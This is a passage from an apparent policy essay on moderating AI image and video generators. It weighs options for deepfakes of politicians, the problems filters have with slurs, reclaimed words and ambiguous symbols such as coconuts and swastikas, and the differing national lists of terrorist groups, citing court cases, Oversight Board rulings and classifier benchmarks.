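| Block prominent people only | Politicians and celebrities | Almost everything | Leaves private people exposed |
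| Allow cartoons, block photorealism | Anyone a fake photograph could harm | Photographic parody | A drawing can still carry a false accusation |
| Let people opt out | People who know about the service | Any politician who opts out | Most private people won't opt out in time |
| Allow and label | Viewers who see the label | Very little | Labels get lost, and some viewers ignore them |

Blocking images and videos of prominent people protects those who can most easily defend themselves. A prime minister can hold a press conference and hire a libel lawyer, which a private citizen usually can't do. Somebody must also decide who counts as prominent, and a list that included ministers but not opposition leaders would favour one side in an election. Google requires approval for photorealistic videos of prominent people, which is milder than a block because it doesn't restrict drawings.

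An opt-out suits actors, who earn their living partly from their faces and voices, but works poorly for politicians, because those who most dislike criticism would be the first to use it.

The rule that allows cartoons but not photorealism is easier for software to apply, because a classifier only has to judge whether a viewer might mistake the picture for a photograph, not whether the prime minister took a bribe. It will make mistakes about oil paintings and computer-game graphics, and it will block harmless absurdities, such as a photorealistic prime minister riding a giant hen. A user can also take an approved cartoon to another service and ask for a realistic version.

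This rule needs a separate check for sound. Much of the effect of Kohls's video came from the voice. A cartoon prime minister with a convincing cloned voice could still mislead people once somebody extracts the audio.

### What should bind the newspaper

None of these policies should be a fixed block. Defamation harms nobody until somebody publishes the picture, lawful uses are common, and a filter can't tell from the picture whether it is defamatory.

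The newspaper should be free to make cartoons of anyone in public life without asking the provider for approval. The provider can reasonably block photorealistic scenes and cloned voices of real people by default on all its models, since most customers don't need them, and then lift the block for the newspaper. Unlike an anonymous account, the newspaper has an editor who decides what to print, an address for complaints, and money that a court can order it to pay. In return, the newspaper should put the word "satire" inside any picture that readers could mistake for real, where cropping it out would visibly damage the picture.

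Private people should keep more protection than public figures. A realistic picture of a neighbour taking a bribe contributes little to public debate, and the neighbour may lose their job before anyone corrects the record. The provider should therefore lift the default block only for people in public life, and ask a newspaper to apply separately for anyone else.

A narrower central rule might be justified for elections. Mendez suggested that California could limit its law to demonstrable falsehoods about the time, place or manner of voting. A provider could check dates against an official calendar and refuse to generate a realistic video of an election official announcing the wrong polling day. A film-maker may occasionally need such a scene, so this rule should allow approved exceptions too.

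Providers can mark every picture as AI-generated without limiting what the newspaper draws. The AI Act requires them to mark AI-generated output in a form that software can detect, and the mark doesn't have to be visible. A determined person may be able to remove it, and a screenshot can destroy some kinds. But if Kohls's video had carried a durable mark, X could have detected it and restored the notice that was missing from Musk's post.

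## Can a filter tell a slur from a quotation, a reclaimed word or an innocent image?

A slur is a word that insults people for their race, religion, sexuality or another group trait. Even a filter that reads a slur in an image perfectly can't tell how the image will be used. For example, a film studio making a drama about the American civil rights movement might ask its fine-tuned model for a mob outside a school, with one man holding a sign that bears the n-word. Someone else could request the same sign and send the picture to a Black classmate.

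### How slurs get into pictures and video

Image models can write a slur on a sign or T-shirt or in a caption, and video models can also have a character speak or sing it. A noose or a burning cross can convey a threat without words, and a picture can pair a group of people with an animal or object that is harmless on its own, as racists do when they draw Black people as monkeys. If an adapter is trained to produce such a caricature from a made-up name, the prompt may contain nothing offensive.

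A few words, such as the n-word, have almost no use except as slurs or in talk about slurs. Whether many other words are slurs depends on who is speaking, to whom, and where. "Negro" is the ordinary Spanish word for black. In Britain, faggots are a kind of meatball, so a butcher may want the word on a poster. Members of a targeted group also sometimes reclaim a slur, even the n-word, by using it among themselves with pride or affection.

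### Coconuts, watermelons and swastikas

In November 2023 Marieha Hussain, a British teacher, carried a placard at a pro-Palestinian march. It showed the faces of the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the home secretary, Suella Braverman, on coconuts under a palm tree, according to the BBC's *Woman cleared by court for coconut placard at rally*. "Coconut" can mean someone who is brown on the outside and white on the inside, and so a traitor to their race. Prosecutors charged Hussain with a racially aggravated public order offence.

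The prosecutor called "coconut" a well-known slur. The defence asked to whom it was well known, and noted that the prosecution had called no expert witness, as Hyphen's *Marieha Hussain* (2024) reported. The judge accepted that a term can apply only to people of a certain race without being racially abusive. She found that the placard was political satire and that the prosecution had not proved its case to the criminal standard, according to Ng and White (2024), in *Teacher who held coconut placard of Sunak and Braverman found not guilty*. In 2010, a court in Bristol convicted a councillor of racial harassment for calling an Asian colleague a coconut during a debate. A filter that only identified objects would detect two politicians and coconuts on Hussain's placard. Even a filter trained to recognise the insult would have to classify it as either satire, as in Hussain's case, or racial harassment,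 as in Bristol.

Watermelons are even harder for a filter to judge because they have two political meanings. After the American Civil War, many freed Black people grew and sold watermelons, and racist cartoonists turned the fruit into a standard insult. Its colours also match the Palestinian flag, so supporters of Palestinians use it as a symbol. A picture of a Black woman holding a slice at a march could be a racist joke, a political statement or just a picture of someone eating.

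The swastika has been a sign of good fortune among Hindus, Buddhists and Jains for many centuries. The Nazis usually tilted theirs and set it in black on a white disc against a red background. A classifier can learn this design, which should be enough to clear most pictures of temples and wedding invitations. The direction of the arms is less useful, because many Hindu swastikas turn the same way as the Nazi one. Recognising the Nazi design isn't enough to tell a neo-Nazi poster from a history book.

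### Changing only the picture or only the words

Kiela, Firooz and colleagues at Facebook built a test for this kind of problem in *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (2020). In one of their illustrations, the caption "love the way you smell today" is an insult on a picture of a skunk but a compliment on a picture of roses. The insult also disappears if the skunk stays and the caption becomes a remark about how skunks smell. The researchers looked for similar swaps that made the hateful memes in their collection harmless. *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025) describes one from the collection itself, in which the word "blast" suggests an explosion beside a man in traditional dress and a good time beside friends at a party.

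Another of their illustrations shows why a filter can't simply score the picture and the words separately and add the results. "Look how many people love you" is mean over a tumbleweed and kind over a crowd. Change "love" to "hate" and the meanings reverse. Let $p_T$ and $p_C$ be the scores for the tumbleweed and the crowd, and $w_L$ and $w_H$ the scores for the two captions. The filter must put both mean combinations above its threshold and both kind ones below it. But

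$$(p_T + w_L) + (p_C + w_H) = (p_C + w_L) + (p_T + w_H),$$

so the mean pair and the kind pair have the same total, and no choice of scores can work. The filter has to consider the picture and the words together.

In 2020 trained people classified 84.7% of the test memes correctly, and the best model about 69%. Models have improved since then. Herrmann, Eder and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Hate* that GPT-5.1, OpenAI's model from late 2025, correctly classified 80% of a sample from the same collection without special training. It wrongly flagged 22% of the harmless memes and missed 17% of the hateful ones. A small open model they trained on the original labels wrongly flagged only 1% but missed 75%, so a filter can have few false alarms because it flags very little.

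A newer test suggests that some of this improvement doesn't carry over to unfamiliar memes. For *FBHM*, Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues (2026) made ten versions of each of 500 meme designs, changing only the group it was about. GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, scored 74% on the 2020 test and 58% on this one. Two-thirds of the new memes were hateful, so a program that answered "hateful" every time would have scored 67%. The models often missed hate disguised as compassion or as "opposite day". They also flagged counterspeech, which criticises hatred, because it mentions a group and uses hostile words.

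These failures may be fairly easy to reduce. Bhaskar and colleagues adjusted the internal signals of an open model, Qwen-3, using 500 examples, and its accuracy rose from 55% to 76%. The examples used the same 25 techniques as the test, though, so a new kind of joke might still fool it. In *Small Cues, Big Consequences*, Sharma and Patil (2026) trained a filter on memes about LGBTQ+ people, and it scored only 61% on the 2020 collection. The strongest current models are newer than any in these tests and will probably do better. But a meme's meaning is in its picture and caption, whereas the studio's sign and the bully's sign differ only in things outside the picture.

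### Whose words get flagged by mistake?

The 2020 test can't show how filters handle slurs, because Kiela and colleagues removed memes containing them. The best evidence comes from written posts. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight AI systems on 300 posts containing the n-word, the f-word (a slur for gay men) or the b-word (an insult to women). People from the targeted groups had judged whether each use was reclaimed or hostile, assuming the writer belonged to the group.

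About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a system that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only two of the eight systems did better, and only after the researchers added definitions to the prompt. WildGuard, a safety filter built mainly for conversations with chatbots, flagged every reclaimed post as harmful. The systems agreed least with the community's judgements on the n-word, where nearly all of them did worse than chance, and most on the b-word, which people of all kinds use casually. Black people who use a reclaimed word are therefore the most likely to lose a harmless post. All eight systems are from 2024 or earlier.

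Dialect causes similar mistakes. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on widely used collections of tweets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a collection of queer slang, confirms that toxicity classifiers are more likely to misjudge harmless examples that contain reclaimed slurs. If an image provider runs the same kind of classifier on prompts and on the words in pictures, a Black comedian or a Pride organiser will probably be refused more often than other customers, though neither study tested image generators.

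Asking the community doesn't produce a clear rule either. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected 21 people's judgements of these 300 posts and measured how much members of the same group agreed. On a scale where 1 means full agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance, the n-word scored 0.06, the f-word 0.15 and the b-word 0.21. The researchers recruited this small sample through networks for people working in AI, so it can't represent whole communities. But if people who share an identity disagree this much, a filter scores poorly partly because the question has no settled answer.

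A filter might do better with information about the speaker. In *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026) had a model guess from a person's posts and profile whether that person was LGBTQ+, then used the guess to help detect reclaimed slurs, but the results were about the same as without it. Even if the guess had helped, a provider shouldn't guess its users' sexuality to decide which jokes they may make.

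### Racist AI videos on social platforms

In July 2025 Media Matters, an American media watchdog, reported on racist videos that had spread on TikTok. Many carried the watermark of Veo 3, Google's video model, and some portrayed Black people as monkeys. One had more than 14 million views. Google's policy already banned hate speech, but that had not stopped users from making such videos.

Politicians have shared this kind of material too. In September 2025 President Trump posted an AI video that put a sombrero and a moustache on Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats. Jeffries called it racist, while Vice-President JD Vance called it funny. In February 2026 Trump's account posted and later deleted a video that included a clip of Barack and Michelle Obama's faces on the bodies of apes. A sombrero gives a filter little reason to block an image, but a filter could reasonably flag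 a request to put a Black couple's faces on apes.

View counts show that these videos reached many people, but not how they affected viewers. They also don't show how often people try to make such videos or how often a provider refuses. Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026) came closer to measuring that for still images in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*. They wrote prompts intended to promote hatred, ran them on five open models with the external filters off, and had people judge 250 of the pictures. The judges found hateful content in 46% of them. The two models that hobbyists had fine-tuned were no worse overall than the standard ones.

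The researchers then gave 1,500 generated pictures of all kinds, including ordinary ones, to three moderation tools.

| Tool | Share of hateful pictures it flagged | Share of its flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 4.3% | 3.5% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 6.8% | 100% |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | 56.0% | 22.4% |

OpenAI's tool and ShieldGemma had no matching category for hateful pictures, so Giakoumoglou and colleagues counted a high score in any category as a flag. The table therefore reflects the categories companies left out as much as the limits of what software can recognise. The eight judges, all of Greek background, also agreed less about hate than about sex or gore. They disagreed about a picture of a rally with British flags because some saw it as a sign of hostility to outsiders.

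### The law in three countries

| | United States | Germany | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressing hatred of a racial group | Usually protected, unless it is a true threat or is meant and likely to cause imminent lawless action | A crime if it incites hatred in a way that could disturb the public peace | A crime if threatening, abusive or insulting, and intended or likely to stir up racial hatred |
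| Showing a Nazi swastika in public | Usually protected | A crime, with exceptions for art, teaching, research and reporting | No specific ban, though other offences may apply |
| Making a hateful picture and keeping it | Usually protected | Usually lawful, unless the maker intends to distribute it | Usually lawful, unless the maker intends to publish material likely to stir up racial hatred |

American law even protects the commercial use of a slur. In *Matal v. Tam* (2017), the Supreme Court ruled for the Slants, an Asian American rock band that had reclaimed an anti-Asian slur as its name. The government had refused to register the name as a trademark because it disparaged people.

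German law is much stricter, but it still considers purpose. In 2007 the Federal Court of Justice acquitted a man who had sold badges and clothes with crossed-out swastikas, because the designs plainly opposed Nazism. A provider that blocked every Nazi swastika in Germany would block some pictures that German law allows. In all three countries the offence usually depends on what the maker intends to do with the picture or how it reaches other people.

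### How the Oversight Board judges slurs

Meta's Oversight Board has more time and information than a filter. Four of its cases show which facts it relies on.

In 2021 it upheld the removal of a post with old photographs of churches in Baku, the capital of Azerbaijan. The Russian text called Azerbaijanis "taziks", which literally means wash bowls but also plays on an ethnic insult. The rest of the post belittled Azerbaijanis as nomads without a history, which showed that the writer meant the insult. A picture of a wash bowl with the same label would be innocent.

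Later that year the board restored a video of Colombian protesters whose chant about the president included a slur against gay men. The board decided that the protest's importance outweighed the slur, and noted that many Colombians also use the word casually. The slur was in the soundtrack, so a filter that checked only the frames would have missed it. Searching the transcript would have caught the word, but the filter would then have blocked a news report.

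In 2022 the board ruled that Meta was wrong to remove an Instagram post that listed Arabic slurs against effeminate men. The writer explained in the caption that they wanted to take away the words' power to hurt. Meta had removed and restored the post twice before the board took the case. Meta's own reviewers could not apply its exception for reclaimed words consistently, so a customer should not expect an automatic filter to do so.

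The fourth case, also from 2022, contained no slur. Somebody had edited a Disney cartoon of the Pied Piper so that rats overran the Croatian city of Knin and the piper drove them out. To recognise the video as hateful, reviewers needed to know that Croatian forces had retaken Knin in 1995 and that most of the Serbs in the area had fled. Meta's reviewers left the video up despite hundreds of reports, apparently because it never named the Serbs. The board ordered its removal because it compared Serbs to rats and celebrated their expulsion.

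### Four ways to handle slurs

**A banned-word list** is cheap, and customers can understand it. It would stop the bully's sign, but also the film studio's, the butcher's poster and the Slants' album cover. It would miss the images of rats and coconuts. People can also evade it easily. For example, Bhaskar and colleagues include memes that refer to race by the computer codes for black and white. A list is useful for flagging requests for a better check, but it shouldn't be the only basis for blocking or allowing them.

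**A classifier that reads context** can compare the prompt, the picture and the soundtrack. Unlike a social network's moderators, it can see the prompt, where a user who wants rats to stand for Serbs may have to say so. But the user can also ask for plain rats and add the caption later in another program. Classifiers can also block too much. *Why Was My Generation Blocked Due to Content Moderation?*, a help page for the video tool Kaiber, lists flags and unreadable text among the common triggers and acknowledges that AI models don't fully understand context.

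**A rule the customer can adjust for a stated purpose** supplies some of the missing information. The studio could tell the provider that it is making a film set in 1960s Alabama, and the provider could allow period slurs on signs and in dialogue for that project. But when Chance and Chang added a line to ShieldGemma's policy explaining that reclaimed slurs were acceptable, the filter flagged fewer harmless posts mainly because it flagged fewer posts of every kind, including hostile ones. A provider should therefore limit an exemption to a particular project and set of users, and not rely on the filter to recognise good intentions.

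**Acting only after an image is shared** lets a platform see who posted it, what the caption says and how people respond. This approach would have suited Hussain's placard, whose meaning came partly from the march. But a video can reach millions of viewers before anyone removes it, and a picture sent privately to a classmate may never reach a moderator. A provider that learns of such a case can still suspend the account used to make the picture.

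For most slurs, the provider should combine the last three options. A classifier that reads context should be on by default, customers with a clear purpose should be able to relax it, and platforms should deal with what gets through. The children's publisher can keep the strictest setting without losing anything.

### Is there a core that should never be allowed?

The best candidate for a fixed block is dehumanising propaganda: pictures that present an ethnic or religious group as vermin, apes or a disease, or that celebrate the murder of its members. Such propaganda has helped prepare the public for atrocities. Nazi propaganda compared Jews to rats, and broadcasters in Rwanda called Tutsis cockroaches before and during the genocide of 1994. Few customers have a use for new material of this kind, and a request that names both the group and the animal is much easier to recognise than a reclaimed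 word.

The case for a fixed block is weaker for hateful images than for a fake nude of a neighbour, because American law usually protects hateful images and most of their harm comes when people see them. Some of the people who need these images are also those who oppose them most. A fixed block would stop a Holocaust museum from animating a 1930s propaganda poster to explain how it worked, and a film studio from putting one on the wall of a set.

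The provider should block this narrow category on every model, and only the provider should be able to lift the block. A museum or studio could apply for an exception that covers one project and expires when the project ends, and the provider could require a visible label on any clip that might be shared on its own. Ordinary customers should not be able to turn the block off by declaring an artistic purpose, since the people who made the TikTok videos could have done the same.

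## Who decides whether a group is terrorist or fighting for freedom?

Governments publish official lists of terrorist groups, but the lists differ from one another and change over time. When Ahmed al-Sharaa addressed the UN General Assembly as Syria's president in September 2025, the UN still had him on a terrorism sanctions list. If a provider had copied that list and blocked every picture of the people and groups on it, a newspaper could not have used its fine-tuned model to illustrate the speech.

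### Why there is no agreed definition

UN members have been negotiating a general treaty against terrorism since India proposed one in 1996. A 1999 treaty on terrorist financing already contains a partial definition, which covers violence meant to kill or seriously injure civilians in order to intimidate a population or pressure a government. The general treaty stalled over exceptions. Some states want to exclude people who fight a foreign occupation, and states also disagree about whether the treaty should cover regular armies.

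The Arab League's 1998 convention shows how such an exception can suit the governments that write it. Armed struggle against foreign occupation isn't terrorism under the convention unless it threatens the territory of an Arab state. A Palestinian group fighting Israel might benefit from this exception, but a Kurdish group seeking independence from Iraq could not.

A group can be both, because "freedom fighter" describes its cause and "terrorist" describes its methods. The African National Congress (ANC) fought apartheid, South Africa's system of white rule. In 1983 its armed wing set off a car bomb outside air force offices in Pretoria, killing 19 people, including civilians. Someone can support the ANC's cause and condemn that bombing, but a list of terrorist groups has to either include the whole group or leave it out.

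### How a group gets onto a list

A committee of the UN Security Council keeps the UN's main terrorism list, which covers al-Qaeda, Islamic State and people and groups linked to them. All 15 council members sit on the committee and decide by consensus. Council members disagree about Hamas and Hezbollah, and neither group is on the list.

In the United States, the Secretary of State can designate a foreign group as a terrorist organization if it engages in terrorism and threatens Americans or national security. The government can also freeze a group's assets under a separate power. The Secretary's list has included several Latin American drug cartels since February 2025, so a provider that copied it would have to block a television drama about the Sinaloa Cartel.

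In Britain, the Home Secretary can ban, or "proscribe", a group with Parliament's approval. According to the UK government's *Proscribed terrorist groups or organisations*, the Home Secretary must believe that the group is concerned in terrorism and that a ban is proportionate. Terrorism can include serious damage to property. ICLR's *Palestine Action proscription judicial review* notes that the Home Secretary has no duty to ban a group that qualifies. It also cites a warning, made before the present law, that governments might come under pressure to target groups they didn't regard as terrorist.

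The EU requires the most agreement before listing a group as terrorist. Under the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2026/455* (2026), all member states must approve the listing, and a court or similar authority must already have decided to investigate, prosecute or convict. Destroying property counts as terrorism only if the destruction is extensive and likely to endanger life or cause major economic loss. The Council reviews the list at least every six months.

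| Group | Who listed it | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| African National Congress | South Africa banned it in 1960 | South Africa lifted the ban in 1990. US immigration law treated members as terrorists until 2008 |
| Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) | US 1997, UK 2001, EU 2002 | Announced its dissolution in May 2025, but the US and EU still list it |
| Hamas | US 1997; UK and EU armed wing 2001 | The EU listed the whole group in 2003 and the UK in 2021 |
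| Hezbollah | US 1997; UK in part 2001; EU military wing 2013 | The UK banned the whole group in 2019, but the EU still lists only the military wing |
| Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS) | UK 2017, UN and US 2018 | The UK removed it in October 2025, the UN in February 2026 and the US fully in August 2026 |
| Palestine Action | UK July 2025 | The High Court ruled the ban unlawful in February 2026 and the Court of Appeal reversed this in June. The Supreme Court has yet to rule |

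HTS, the group that al-Sharaa led, overthrew the Syrian government in December 2024. Governments and the UN then delisted HTS at different times, so for more than a year, whether it was a terrorist group depended on which list one consulted. The UK removed it partly to work more closely with Syria's new rulers, according to the UK government's *UK removes Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham from terrorist organisation list*. The UN lifted its sanctions on al-Sharaa in November 2025 by 14 votes to none, with China abstaining (United Nations, 2025), and removed the group itself on 27 February 2026, according to Abdulghany (2026) in *Delisting “Hay’at Tahrir al-Sham” and “al-Nusra” from UN Sanctions*. The United States lifted one designation in July 2025 and the last one on 24 August 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US removes Syria from state sponsors of terrorism list*.

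The PKK fought the Turkish state for four decades in a conflict that killed tens of thousands of people. In October 2026 its leaders announced that the last fighters had left Turkey. The Levant Files' *PKK Says Its Last Fighters Have Left Turkey* (2026) reports that nobody has independently verified how many weapons remain. Turkey was starting practical steps towards disarmament in early December, according to Euronews' *تركيا تبدأ خطوات تنفيذية لنزع سلاح حزب "العمال الكردستاني"* (2026). Governments can reasonably wait for proof before removing the group from a terrorist list, but this means a list can stay out of date for a long time.

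Even the dispute over regular armies affects the lists. In February 2026 the EU added Iran's Revolutionary Guards, a branch of the Iranian armed forces, to its terrorist list. A newspaper that illustrates articles on Iranian politics could hardly avoid showing them.

### The dispute over Palestine Action

Palestine Action targets arms companies that it links to Israel. On 20 June 2025 its members broke into an air base and damaged two planes. The High Court's *R Ammori v SSHD* (2026) records that the Home Secretary decided that same day to ban the group. The court found that the decision broke the Home Secretary's own policy on bans and unlawfully restricted freedom of expression and assembly, as Global Sanctions' *UK Court of Appeal says decision to proscribe Palestine Action* (2026) explains.

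The Supreme Court heard the case in November. The Jewish Chronicle's *Supreme Court defers verdict on Palestine Action ban appeal* (2026) reports that Huda Ammori, Palestine Action's co-founder, argued that only one per cent of the group's activities could count as terrorism. Al-Monitor's *UK government defends Palestine Action ban in Supreme Court* (2026) reports that the government replied that Palestine Action was not a "non-violent protest group". Both could be right, since a group can hold a hundred protests and commit serious sabotage at one of them. Green's *What the Palestine Action appeal decision tells us about terrorism law* argues that the appeal ruling has added broad ministerial powers to an already broad law.

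The ban has affected far more people than those who broke into the base. Tobin (2026), in *UK ban on Palestine Action is challenged at top court*, reports more than 3,600 arrests linked to support for the group by June 2026, over a third of all terrorism arrests in Britain since 9/11. Many of these supporters had sat in a public square holding a sign. If a provider blocked the group's name on every model, a newspaper could not use one to illustrate one of the largest civil disobedience campaigns in recent British history.

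### What the law forbids

American law makes it a crime to knowingly give "material support" to a foreign group designated as terrorist, with a sentence of up to 20 years. Support includes money, weapons, training, expert advice and services. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), a human rights group wanted to teach the PKK to settle disputes peacefully through international law and to petition the UN. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the government could forbid even this, because such help could free up the PKK's resources for violence and make the group look legitimate. The dissenting judges saw no good evidence that teaching people to petition the UN would help terrorism.

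The Court also said the law doesn't cover independent advocacy. An American who generates an admiring PKK poster on their own initiative is therefore exercising free speech, while someone who makes the same poster at the PKK's request may be committing a crime.

British law covers more speech. It is an offence to invite support for a banned group, or to express a supportive opinion while reckless about whether it will encourage others to support the group. Under a separate law, praising terrorism is an offence if the praise encourages people to copy the acts. People also may not display a flag or logo in public, or publish an image of one, in a way that arouses reasonable suspicion that they support a banned group, according to *Guidance on proscribed organisations*, which the climate group Extinction Rebellion wrote to keep its activists out of legal trouble.

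A 2017 EU directive requires member states to punish public messages that advocate terrorist offences, including by glorifying attacks, if the messages create a danger that someone will commit such an offence. National laws can go further. Germany, for example, bans the public display of PKK symbols. An EU regulation also requires websites that share users' posts to remove terrorist content within an hour of an official order, but exempts material shared for education, journalism, art or research.

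### Could generating a picture be a crime?

Most of these offences involve an audience or a group that benefits. A person who generates an image of a PKK flag and shows it to nobody hasn't displayed it in public, invited anyone to support the group, or given the group anything. The EU's one-hour rule likewise covers services that share users' material with the public, so it could apply to a provider's public gallery but probably not to a picture that only the user receives.

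The provider's liability is less clear. Britain's Terrorism Act 2006 covers people who distribute terrorist publications and those who provide a service that enables others to obtain them. The provider would have to intend to encourage terrorism or be reckless about doing so. A company that tries to block such material is unlikely to meet that test, but one that ignores repeated warnings might. No court seems to have applied this offence to an image generator.

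In the United States, the greater risk comes from who the customer is. A provider that knowingly hosted a fine-tuned model for Hamas would be supplying a service to a designated group, even if the model generated only pictures of flowers. Providers therefore have good reason to check customers against the lists of designated groups. Whether other customers may use a model to depict a listed group is a separate question.

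### Five pictures with the same flag

The PKK's flag could appear in pictures with quite different purposes.

| Kind of picture | Example | What identifies its purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment propaganda | A heroic fighter beneath the flag, with the words "Join us" | The call to join, and who distributes the picture |
| News illustration | Fighters burning their rifles beneath the flag | The event and the article beside it |
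| History | A mountain camp in the 1990s, for a museum | The museum's explanation |
| Fiction | The recruitment poster above, on a café wall in a film | The story around it |
| Protest | A marcher with the flag, calling for the release of the PKK's jailed founder, Abdullah Öcalan | The political demand |

A flag detector would treat all five alike. A classifier that reads the words could tell the recruitment poster from the news picture, but it would confuse the poster with the film prop, because the two may be the same file.

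Protest is especially easy to mistake for support. In 2021 Meta's Oversight Board overturned the removal of an Instagram post that called for a discussion of Öcalan's isolation in prison. Meta had an internal rule that permitted such posts but had lost track of it for three years. A provider could make the same mistake, so it should test regularly that its filter still applies the exceptions it has promised customers.

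### How extremists have used generated images

In November 2023 Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that helps platforms deal with extremist material, reported that it had archived more than 5,000 AI-generated items from terrorist and violent extremist channels. It described this as early experimentation. In May 2024 the *Washington Post* reported on AI-generated news presenters in videos by Islamic State supporters. The SITE Intelligence Group, which monitors extremists, traced the series to the days after the attack on a Moscow concert hall that March. Europol, the EU's police agency, has also reported that extremists of various ideologies use generative AI for propaganda.

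These findings show that extremists have adopted the tools, but not that the resulting material recruits more people or leads to more attacks. Islamic State was already producing polished magazines and videos in 2014, before image generators of this kind existed. AI probably helps small groups and lone supporters most, because they lack designers and film crews. The early count is also a poor guide to how much such material exists now, because image tools have improved greatly since 2023.

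### The ruling on "shaheed"

"Shaheed" is an Arabic word often translated as "martyr", but people also use it for victims of accidents, war and political violence, and in some communities it is a personal name. Meta removed every post that used it for a person on the company's list of dangerous individuals, even in a news report. According to the Oversight Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”*, Meta believed the word probably led to more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms.

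The list includes everyone the US government designates as a terrorist, so a US designation could affect how a family in Beirut was allowed to describe a dead relative. Meta accepted that it was removing posts that didn't praise anyone, particularly posts by Arabic speakers. It had begun reconsidering the rule in 2020 but couldn't agree on a replacement.

In March 2024 the Oversight Board told Meta to end the blanket ban. It recommended removing a post that calls a listed person "shaheed" only if the post breaks another rule or contains one of three signals of violence:

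- a picture of a weapon
- a statement that someone intends to use or carry a weapon, or should do so
- a reference to an event that Meta has designated, such as a terrorist attack

Even then, posts that report on, neutrally discuss or condemn the person should stay up. Some of the people the board consulted, including counterterrorism experts, stressed the lack of evidence that using the word this way causes violence. Others feared that lifting all restrictions on the word would make terrorist groups seem normal and help them recruit.

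Meta first tested the proposal on real posts. In July 2024, its *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)* reported that the three signals caught the most potentially harmful content without restricting too much speech, and the company committed to adopting them. CyberWell's *Meta’s Oversight Board Loosens Policy Regulating Glorification of Violence* argued that the board had weakened protection against material that celebrates killers. Meta's test is some evidence against that, though the company didn't publish the posts it examined.

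Meta still keeps its list secret, which SMEX, a Lebanese digital rights group, has criticised. The company said in 2024 that it won't consider removing a group while the US government designates that group as terrorist. Under that rule, Meta wouldn't have considered removing HTS until August 2026, six months after the UN removed it from its own list.

An image provider would need to adapt Meta's rules. Meta removes a photograph of a listed person if it has no caption, because the user's intent is unclear. Pictures from an image generator rarely have captions, so the same rule would block nearly all pictures of listed people. The weapon signal would also be too broad, since historical pictures of armed groups usually show weapons. A provider could instead use the prompt as evidence of intent and treat a weapon as a reason for a closer check.

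### Shared databases of terrorist content

In 2017 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which runs a shared database of hashes. When one company finds a terrorist video, it can add the video's hash so that the others can look for copies. Each company decides for itself what to remove. At first the database concentrated on groups on the UN's list, so it covered Islamist groups much better than white supremacists. The forum later added categories such as attackers' manifestos.

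As with CSAM, hash matching can check what users upload but misses newly generated pictures. It can also remove terrorist videos that the public needs as evidence, a problem that CSAM matching mostly avoids. In 2017 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander, based largely on videos of killings that had appeared on social media. In 2020 Human Rights Watch checked 5,396 pieces of online content that its reports had cited and found that 619, or 11%, were gone, though not all because of terrorism rules or the shared database.

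This criticism applies less to image providers. If a provider refuses to edit an execution video, the investigator still has the original. But the refusal may stop the investigator from blurring a witness's face before publication, so here too a person should review a match before the provider suspends anyone.

Mistakes also affect some language groups more than others. In 2022 the consultancy BSR reviewed how Meta had handled posts about the fighting between Israel and Hamas in May 2021. It found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic posts than Hebrew ones per user, partly because Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. It also noted that Palestinians are more likely to break rules based on lists of terrorist groups, because such groups are part of their government and politics. A Palestinian newspaper that used a list-based image filter would have the same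 problem when it illustrated local news.

### Three rules for one picture

Suppose the newspaper wants to illustrate the end of the PKK's war. It asks for an image of six fighters, looking tired but proud, placing their rifles on a fire beneath the group's flag.

A provider that blocks by list would refuse, because the PKK is on the American and European lists. This rule is quick to apply, and it spares the company from judging foreign wars. But it would also block a picture of the disarmament that those governments have been demanding. In the 1980s, it could have blocked posters calling for Nelson Mandela's release if the provider had used South Africa's list. It could also miss pictures that glorify killers who belong to no listed group, such as the man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in 2019.

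A provider that blocks by conduct would refuse pictures that praise attacks on civilians, recruit people for them, or teach people how to carry them out. The picture of the fighters at the fire does none of this, so the newspaper would get it. The rule applies equally to rebels and armies, and doesn't require anyone to decide whose cause is just. The provider would allow a poster celebrating the ANC's struggle but refuse one celebrating the civilian deaths in Pretoria.

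But effective propaganda often contains no violence. In 2015 the researcher Charlie Winter catalogued a month of Islamic State's output and found that just over half of it was about civilian life under the group's rule. A conduct rule would allow the newspaper's dignified picture, which the PKK could then put on its own website. I think a provider should accept this risk, because a filter that blocked every flattering picture of a listed group would also block much of the news about it.

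If the provider applied local lists instead, it would refuse the picture to a newspaper in Berlin but provide it to one in Zurich, because Switzerland has not banned the PKK. This would respect national decisions, but the provider would also have to enforce lists that governments use against peaceful people. In 2024 Russia added what it calls the "international LGBT movement" to its list of terrorists and extremists. A provider that followed that list would have to refuse a Russian customer a picture of a Pride march.

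Blocking everything that shows a group on a local list would also block more than many local laws forbid. Germany restricts the PKK's symbols but makes exceptions for reporting, so the newspaper in Berlin could probably print the picture legally. A provider that has to obey local law should apply the law's exceptions and block only what it forbids.

The provider should judge pictures by conduct. It should use lists to screen customers, and a listed group's name or flag in a request can trigger a closer check but shouldn't decide the result. The block on praise, recruitment and instructions for attacks on civilians can apply to every model. For praise and recruitment, the provider should be able to approve exceptions for a named project, so that the film studio can have its poster on the café wall. It should not make exceptions for usable instructions, because a working bomb diagram is just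 as dangerous in a film, and the studio can use one that doesn't work.

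## How often does a shared filter get it wrong, and who bears the cost?

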